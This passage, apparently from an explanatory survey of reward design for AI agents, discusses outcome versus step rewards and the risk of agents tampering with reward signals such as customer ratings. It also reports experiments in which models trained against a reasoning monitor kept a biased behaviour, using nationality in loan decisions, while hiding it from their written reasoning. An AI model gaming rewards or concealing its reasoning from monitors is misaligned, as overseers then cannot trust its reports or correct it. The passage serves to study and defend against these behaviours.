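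Other work on agents describes similar problems and remedies. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) reports that more frequent rewards made agents more likely to answer, but could also go to incomplete answers when points for format and process did not depend on correctness. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), agents that use Atlassian's workplace software receive step bonuses only if they have made a usable change in the system. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), the environment calculates progress from a website's underlying records, not from the agent's own account of what it has done.

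How often the agent receives a reward also matters. Suppose a task has five equally important subgoals and the agent completes one at action 4 of 20. A reward based on the current state would give the agent 0.2 for that subgoal at every action from 4 to 20, for a total of 3.4. *ViStep-RL* (2026) gives 0.2 once, when the agent completes the subgoal. It also subtracts 0.2 for each erroneous action in a task of this size. An agent that completes all five subgoals with two errors therefore ends with 0.6, while one that makes no errors ends with 1. A reward for the result alone would give both agents the same score.

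Rewarding steps only after success conflicts with the tampering argument, because the reward for an early action depends on what happens later. The risk of tampering is small if success means that the right entry appears in a database that the agent can't alter except by doing the task. It is larger if success means a good customer rating, which the agent may be able to influence. This fits the general rule proposed by Uesato and colleagues of using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere.

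Neither kind of reward makes it safe for an agent to learn by trial and error on a live system. Verma advises training and testing in a sandbox, a copy of the system where actions have no real effects. In normal use, a person should confirm any action that is risky or hard to reverse.

### Scoring actions and scoring thoughts

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer could score that text as well as the actions. Researchers have found that penalising objectionable reasoning can remove it from the text without stopping the behaviour.

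The loan experiment shows a similar gap between text and behaviour: the summaries passed the monitor, but nationality still affected the decisions. The penalty may not have caused this gap. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still conveyed nationality indirectly instead of stating it, perhaps because it already tended to avoid mentioning it before this training.

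Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to combine a monitor's score with ordinary reinforcement learning over many steps unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning.

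This practice is compatible with scoring the steps of a mathematical solution, because the two kinds of text have different uses. A pupil who asks for a worked solution needs the steps as much as the answer, so a wrong step is a defect whatever the model was computing internally. Uesato and colleagues point out that reasoning steps are the only actions a model can take in GSM8K.

When an agent deletes a file, the result of its work is the change to the file system. Its written reasoning is useful mainly as evidence of why it acted, and that evidence becomes less reliable if training rewards reasoning that looks good to a grader. A developer can score the deletion and leave the reasoning unscored for use in monitoring.

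The same model may write both kinds of text, such as rough notes followed by a proof. A developer could score the proof line by line and leave the notes unscored. Many of the mathematics experiments had only one text, which served as both the model's working and its finished solution. Scoring its steps was reasonable because the researchers wanted correct solutions, but a high-scoring solution is weak evidence of how the model found its answer.
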